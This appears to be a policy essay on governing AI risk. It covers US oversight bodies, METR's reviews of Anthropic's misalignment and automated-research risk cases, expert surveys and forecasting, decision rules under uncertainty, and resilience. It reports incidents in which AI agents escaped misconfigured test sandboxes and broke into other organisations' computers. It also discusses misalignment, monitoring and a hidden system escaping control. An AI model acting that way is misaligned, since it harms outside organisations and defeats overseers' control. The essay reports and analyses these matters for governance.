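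CAISSI's line of command is also changing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials there, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen, since gaining influence over decisions often means losing independence.

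Companies take part in federal testing voluntarily. In June the president ordered a scheme for the government to examine advanced systems before release. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has not published its framework for evaluating what these systems can do. In September the president and six companies signed a one-page accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised safety policies with internal controls, audits, risk reviews and outside evaluations. The president called this "self-policing". State law goes a little further. California, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

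The Super Intelligence Force, a task force the president announced on 4 October, may propose something firmer. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that it has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cyber-security, civil liberties, standards for advanced systems and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

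Its charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a requirement would give future risk modellers much better data, but a task force can only recommend it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

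| | Builds the model | Checks it | Sets the threshold | Can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Manufacturer | Regulator, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Regulator | Regulator |
| American reactors | Operator | Other operators' engineers, then the regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
| AI in the EU | Developer | AI Office and some outside evaluators | Developer, though the AI Office can object | European Commission |
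| AI in Britain | Developer, with some government research | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Developer | Developer |
| AI in the United States | Developer | CAISSI and private evaluators, by agreement | Developer | Developer |

### International bodies

International organisations set some of the standards in older industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization made safety management systems a required standard in 2013, and national nuclear regulators follow standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI has two international scientific bodies but no equivalent standard-setter.

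The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. It summarises the evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and available safeguards, and deliberately avoids recommending policies. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. The members serve in a personal capacity and are to produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

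Neither body can demand a company's data, so both depend mainly on what companies and researchers choose to publish. They could still help with the third job, because if governments ever negotiated a shared threshold, rival countries would all need to accept the same account of the evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, has done the most detailed outside checking of any AI company's risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an independent guide to the 186-page report, finds the misalignment case the most formal of the three.

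Anthropic makes that case through a chain of claims. It argues that its systems probably have no strong ability to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from whatever remains. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, the AI system being assessed.

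In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because they thought the systems were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

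The reasons for the agreement matter more than the agreement. If a risk is low because the systems have limited ability, it will rise as the systems improve, and Anthropic's were improving quickly.

Jurkovic and colleagues could verify very little, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that the public version leaves out led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing and obtained only minor changes, and METR did not alter its conclusions.

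METR had much better access for its second review, which covered automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the systems of mid-July. But it found it plausible that these systems had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. In aviation or nuclear power, the regulator would decide whether a company had crossed such a threshold, but here Anthropic's judgement counted even if METR disagreed.

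In earlier reviews, METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found its reasoning unsatisfactory. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. A nuclear regulator can withhold a licence until the operator produces a better argument, but METR could only publish its opinion.

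Outside checking still helped, because preparing for it led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber-security tests and found three incidents in which its systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's own staff noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

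Having access to only one company also leaves comparisons between companies unsettled. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes research that OpenAI published in November, with richer data than METR could release about Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found a small increase in its rate of progress, while METR had found a rough doubling at Anthropic. The companies may differ, or the two studies may have measured different things. A checker with the same access rights at both companies could find out which explanation is correct.

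METR tried something closer to this earlier in the year, in a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that repeated assessments of a whole company are much more promising for assessing misalignment than checks on a single system when it goes on sale. This makes sense because companies use their newest systems internally before the public can.

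### Proposals to divide the work by law

Touzet and colleagues describe one possible arrangement. Regulators would require developers to model their systems' risks to a common standard, and independent experts would audit the risk models. Regulators would then compare the estimated harm with thresholds they had set in advance and decide whether the company could release the system.

They add that some harms are so severe that no chance of them is acceptable, and that regulators should demand proof that a system is safe from them. They acknowledge that nobody can currently supply such proof for an advanced AI system. A strict reading of the rule would therefore keep many systems off the market. They call for more research into AI that engineers can prove safe.

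The US Navy's submarine safety programme suggests a more modest use of fixed rules. Touzet and colleagues explain that the programme does not certify submarines on the basis of probabilities, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead produce measurements and test results that others can check. This approach would suit the cause of Anthropic's four incidents. The company had told its systems that they were in a simulation without internet access, but misconfigured tests had left the connection live. A regulator could require proof that a test network has no route to the internet, without estimating how often an AI system would use one.

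Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its systems. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic has begun by offering this access to six METR staff.

The blogger Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and they can impose penalties on it. But legal power is not enough if supervisors don't use it in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, about three times the average for similar banks.

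### Capture, secrecy and lack of staff

Many objections to these proposals concern regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Personal ties can lead to capture, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. One co-author of its research on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and its new rules would require a person in that position to withdraw from the work. Gyges thinks that METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably not meet the stricter rules that apply to accountants auditing a company.

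A company can also capture a regulator by helping to write the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected to a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin said the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block an AI system. Amodei replied that Anthropic had often supported safety measures that cost it money, and that he had called in June for the government to have the power to block releases. Legislators need the companies' knowledge to write workable rules, so they can't avoid this problem completely, but they can limit it by publishing who proposed which clause.

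Secrecy is harder to deal with because some of it is legitimate. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals, and details of an AI system's hacking skills could help criminals. Each outside checker also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI systems. In May, others probed METR's computers and tried to reach internal data through an opening it had left by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

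Nuclear and banking regulators handle similar problems by reviewing confidential material that they are legally required to protect. A public AI regulator could do the same, but people would then have to trust its conclusions, and CAISSI's sudden silence shows how easily a government can stop reporting its conclusions. A regulator could publish its thresholds and verdicts while withholding the evidence. It could also copy a rule from METR's second review that let METR say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

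A mandated system would also need far more specialists than governments employ now. The NRC has well over 2,000 staff to oversee about 100 reactors of a few well-understood types. CAISI's budget would pay for perhaps a few dozen experienced engineers, and AI companies can outbid it for them. The NRC recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, and Congress could fund an AI regulator the same way. Even with that money, training enough specialists would take time, and hiring them away from METR and similar groups would leave fewer people to check AI systems independently.

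### What specialists thought of the legal options

The evidence on which of these measures experts favour comes largely from the RAND study by Romanosky and colleagues, in which 24 specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. The specialists were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end they had become more sceptical that most were feasible.

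The panel considered voluntary safety standards and incentives for companies to find and disclose risks the most promising measures. It ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising. It also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest working through the states, industry and non-profits. They recommend well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

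This ranking is nearly the reverse of practice in aviation and nuclear power, which both depend on mandatory standards and checks. Part of the reason is that the panel judged measures on feasibility as well as desirability. A specialist who thought mandatory audits would prevent the most harm could still have marked them down because they expected Congress to reject them. Such a judgement is partly a forecast of American politics, and it offers little guidance on what Britain or the EU should do.

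The forecast is also dated, because the panel answered more than a year before AI agents broke out of company tests and hacked other organisations, and before six companies promised the White House that they would accept audits. If RAND asked a new panel the same questions and reported the answers on feasibility and desirability separately, Congress could see whether specialists doubt that mandatory audits would work or only doubt that Congress would vote for them.

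## The dispute over assigning probabilities to AI risks

A risk threshold is useful only if someone can work out whether an activity exceeds it, and public bodies disagree about whether anyone can do that for AI. The British scenarios give no likelihoods. RAND told the US government that nobody can know how likely AI is to take control from humanity over the next century. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives percentages from 272 specialists for 24 AI risks.

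Supporters of assigning probabilities argue that a government can't prepare for everything, so it needs a common measure to trade some risks off against others. They say words such as "unlikely" don't provide one, because people read them differently and nobody can show afterwards that a forecast worded that way was wrong. They conclude that officials should state probabilities, even rough ones.

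Opponents argue that a probability can guide policy only if it rests on data about similar events, or on a stable mechanism that people understand well enough to calculate the odds, and that neither exists for AI catastrophes. In their view, an unsupported number misleads officials more than having no number would, because it still looks like a measurement. They say officials should describe the danger and admit that they don't know how likely it is.

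### What numbers add to a decision

Hardly anyone disputes that governments weigh risks against each other. Even the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are among the best-known critics of putting numbers on AI catastrophe, accept that governments must prioritise. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), they point out that no government worries much about alien invasion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future) adds that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting.

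A finance ministry that gave £500 million to flood defences and £5 million to planning for AI emergencies would struggle to defend the split without some view of how likely floods and AI emergencies are. The split alone doesn't reveal those probabilities, since the ministry may think that flood walls work better than AI plans.

The claim that probabilities provide a common measure of risk is weaker, because comparing risks also requires a measure of how bad each outcome would be. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to treat a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the permanent entrenchment of an authoritarian government as equally harmful. They acknowledge that the harm from entrenchment may be closer to that of 100 million deaths. Two risks with a 10% chance of "catastrophe" are equally serious only to someone who accepts those equivalences.

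The complaint about vague words has better support, since Britain's risk register has conflicting labels for one likelihood band. Numerical forecasts can be scored, because if a forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 separate events, about ten of them should happen. But forecasters can only be scored on dates that have arrived, so nobody will be able to score a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 in time to use the result.

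Governments could try to get round this by trusting the long-range views of people whose short-range forecasts came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests the idea using a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate prediction) answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By the time of the analysis, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100. Governments can therefore use numerical forecasts to hold forecasters to account over a few years, but the forecasts are much less useful for settling who is right about the end of the century.

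### Whether forecasters have anything to work from

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and personal judgement. Car insurers use induction from records of thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change an estimate by 20%. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparable cases for extinction caused by AI. None of these is evidence about whether somebody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

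In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article recommends the same rigour for claims about AI. But the physicists had equations for the reactions, and nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of an AI system that doesn't exist yet. If officials accepted only calculations of this quality, they couldn't call AI either dangerous or safe.

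That leaves personal judgement, which Kaplan and Garrick would not see as a defect, because they hold that a probability always expresses a state of knowledge. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, by an international relations scholar, takes a middle position, accepting percentages as long as everyone understands that they express someone's confidence and are nothing like lottery odds.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this with a political argument. Private investors can act on a hunch, but a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If it banned companies from releasing downloadable AI models, the people who lost out could ask where the 10% came from, and "experts feel that way" would be a poor reply. The argument is strong against burdensome bans but much weaker against precautions that impose little burden, such as working out who can disconnect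 a data centre. It also applies to a government that allows a risky release, because that government exposes people to danger based on a belief that many of them reject.

Modellers of AI risk have no data on extinction, but they can draw a baseline for ransomware from police reports and payment records. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say only that useful models of existential risk are infeasible, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its standing panel of AI experts. Ministers who hear that "AI risk can't be quantified" should therefore ask which risk the speaker means.

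The evidence that a bad estimate misleads people more than no estimate is mostly anecdotal. In the autumn, public figures competed over their "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a disaster for humanity. Hegemon lists 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two veterans of arguments over environmental catastrophe, recommends instead examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind such figures.

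Careful surveys can contain errors too. Readers discussing *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, found that one question asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI's progress. The institute, which had reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, revised its report.

But leaving out probabilities can also mislead people. Canada's scenario for 2040 had no probability attached, yet it reached voters as if it were a forecast. And readers could find the fault in the panel's report only because it gave a precise answer to a precise question.

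### What 272 specialists estimated

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi survey between September and November 2025. Participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed every round. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. The 24 risks come from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 entries from earlier lists, and range from loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

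For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. Participants did this first assuming business as usual, with governments and companies adding no new precautions against AI risks, and then assuming that both make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

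Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it stayed above 10% for five and at or above 5% for all 24. The table lists four of the risks the panel rated most severe.

| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
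| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably linked. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows.

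The percentages are less startling than they look because the definition of a catastrophe includes financial losses. Anterola and colleagues used an estimate that cyber attacks already cost the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by only 4% and kept it there for five years, the extra losses would reach $100 billion. A participant could reasonably have called that a catastrophe, though it would be far less severe than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues had first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some harms had already passed that level.

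The choice of participants probably pushed the figures up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each person rated the risks closest to their own work. Of the 826 people invited through channels the researchers could track, 163 took part. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In earlier tournaments, forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths.

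Participants disagreed most about how much weight to put on catastrophe, and an average hides that disagreement. The range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. The ranges for all four risks in the table overlap, so the ranking of the risks is unreliable. The drop between the columns may be more useful to a government, because it shows where specialists expect ordinary precautions to help. They expected precautions to help far more against reckless competition than against unemployment and inequality, where the estimated risk stayed above 10%. But participants may have imagined quite different precautions, because the researchers kept the description brief to avoid steering them.

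### How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists both expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute looked at four AI milestones, three of them scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The least accurate forecasts were for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%.

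The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. A general habit of expecting too little from technology therefore can't explain the errors on AI. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, but combining their forecasts improved accuracy a great deal.

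Forecasts over a single year have done better. The research group Epoch AI reports the median answers from a survey about 2025 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
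| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and two were too low. The largest error was in the forecast for hacking, the most important skill in the cyber models.

AI progress quickly overtook forecasts for 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores a range of predictions, including Todd's own. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more bullish forecast than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September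 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Forecasts can also be too aggressive. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same writers, estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. That is close for a scenario that many readers thought absurd. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

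Governments can now obtain forecasts far more cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems predict ordinary events about as well as top human forecasters. But policymakers need conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a test about a year ago found AI systems significantly worse at these, and that specialists think the systems still trail superforecasters.

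### Choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

Analysts have methods for choosing a policy without assigning probabilities. For example, a government could wait, prepare moderately or prepare fully, and AI could develop slowly, steadily or in a sudden take-off. The scores below are invented, and higher scores are better.

| Policy | Slow | Steady | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −40 | 45 |
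| Prepare moderately | 7 | 6 | −5 | 10 |
| Prepare fully | −5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's score in a given future and the score of the best policy for that future. If the government waits and take-off comes, it scores −40, whereas full preparation would have scored 5, so its regret is 45. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here the rule selects moderate preparation, and using it doesn't require estimating how likely take-off is.

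A rough probability can reach the same answer. Suppose officials agree on a 30% chance of steady progress and call the chance of take-off *p*, which leaves 70% − *p* for slow progress. The expected scores are:

- waiting: 8.2 − 50*p*
- moderate preparation: 6.7 − 12*p*
- full preparation: −2 + 10*p*

Moderate preparation beats waiting once *p*, the chance of take-off, exceeds about 4%, and full preparation beats moderate preparation only above about 40%. Two officials who put the chance at 5% and 35% should therefore choose the same policy. They don't need to agree on the number, but they do need to know that it is above 4%. That lower threshold would rise to 6.6% if the chance of steady progress were 10% instead of 30%, and fall to 1.3% if it were 50%.

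The superforecasters' record shows why that can still be hard. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and 2.3% to the Olympiad gold. A 9.7% forecast for take-off would have justified moderate preparation, while a 2.3% forecast would have justified waiting. An error of a few points matters only near a crossing point between policies, but nobody can be sure in advance which side of it a bad forecast will fall on.

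The scores matter as much as the probabilities. If waiting scored −400 in a take-off, the crossing point would drop from 4% to about 0.4%. This supports Homeland Security Newswire's objection that almost any cost looks tolerable once extinction enters a calculation, because a large enough assumed loss can justify full preparation against a danger that almost certainly isn't real.

The minimax regret rule also has faults. It treats every listed future equally, so whoever writes the list has a strong influence on the result. If officials remove take-off as implausible, the rule selects waiting. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. For example, a crash programme that scores −20, −10 and 30 raises the best possible score in a take-off to 30. The largest regrets become 35 for moderate preparation, 25 for full preparation and 30 for the crash programme, so the rule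 switches to full preparation even though the scores for moderate and full preparation have not changed.

Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed, puts more effort into improving the options. Analysts test a proposed policy against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, redesign the policy and test it again. In the example, moderate preparation fails in a take-off, so the government might agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing most AI research, and prepare contracts and powers that let it expand its preparations quickly when those signs appear. If this lowered the score by one point in the slow and steady futures but raised it from −5 to 2 in a take-off, the largest regret would fall from 10 to 4.

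Whether the extra readiness is worthwhile still depends on the probability of take-off. It loses one point in most futures and gains seven in a take-off, so it raises the average score only if the chance of take-off is more than one in eight. An official who thinks the chance is 10% could accept the analysis and sensibly decline the extra readiness. The method is most valuable for finding the weakness and working out what would fix it, after which officials have a much easier question about probability to answer than the one they started with.

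### Resilience in place of prediction

Some researchers want governments to put less effort into predicting harm and more into limiting it. In December 2026 Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé published a guide for policymakers with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide advises governments to reduce weaknesses, stop harm from spreading, and keep their ability to change course as they learn more, as the three explain in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's AI blog. A hospital, for example, could train staff to work without its AI system, keep that system off the network that runs its ventilators, and sign contracts it can leave.

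They reason that officials know AI can help with some cyber attacks but can't say how many more attacks will follow. Waiting to find out is also a choice, because AI use is spreading in the meantime. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capable systems to remain widely available, so making each developer's system safe can't be enough. They also think AI will keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't depend on doubting the technology's progress. They were announcing a new research organisation with resilience on its agenda, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

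This approach has a clear advantage over methods that need a table of possible futures, because people who disagree about AI can vote for the same budget. A tested backup for the water system is useful whether criminals, a software fault or a rogue AI agent causes the failure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) provides a way to judge how vulnerable and how resilient a country is to advanced AI, which would help officials decide what to fund first.

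Declining to assign probabilities doesn't remove them altogether. In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but they present their picture of slow change as the median outcome, which implies about a 50% chance of faster or more extreme change. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. How much weight that harm should get depends on how likely the slow future is. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that the important question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology.

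Resilience is also slow to build. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to affect the economy gradually, mainly because they believe organisations change more slowly than AI does. The same reasoning applies to the water companies and hospitals that would have to do most of the preparing. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* concedes that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Attackers could therefore be ready years before the defences are. The essay also attributes the lack of investment so far to slow federal policymaking, and warns that governments that neglect resilience may end up with harsher and less effective controls.

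The most serious objection concerns irreversible harm. Backup systems help a country through a month without power, but they would do little after a permanent loss of control over AI. Advocates can reply that smaller failures would probably come before a disaster on that scale, and that stronger defences could stop it at one of those stages. This is plausible for an AI agent that has to break into one network after another. It is less convincing if a very capable system stayed hidden until it no longer needed to. The value of other measures that gain time, such as delaying a release, then depends on how likely officials think this second scenario is.
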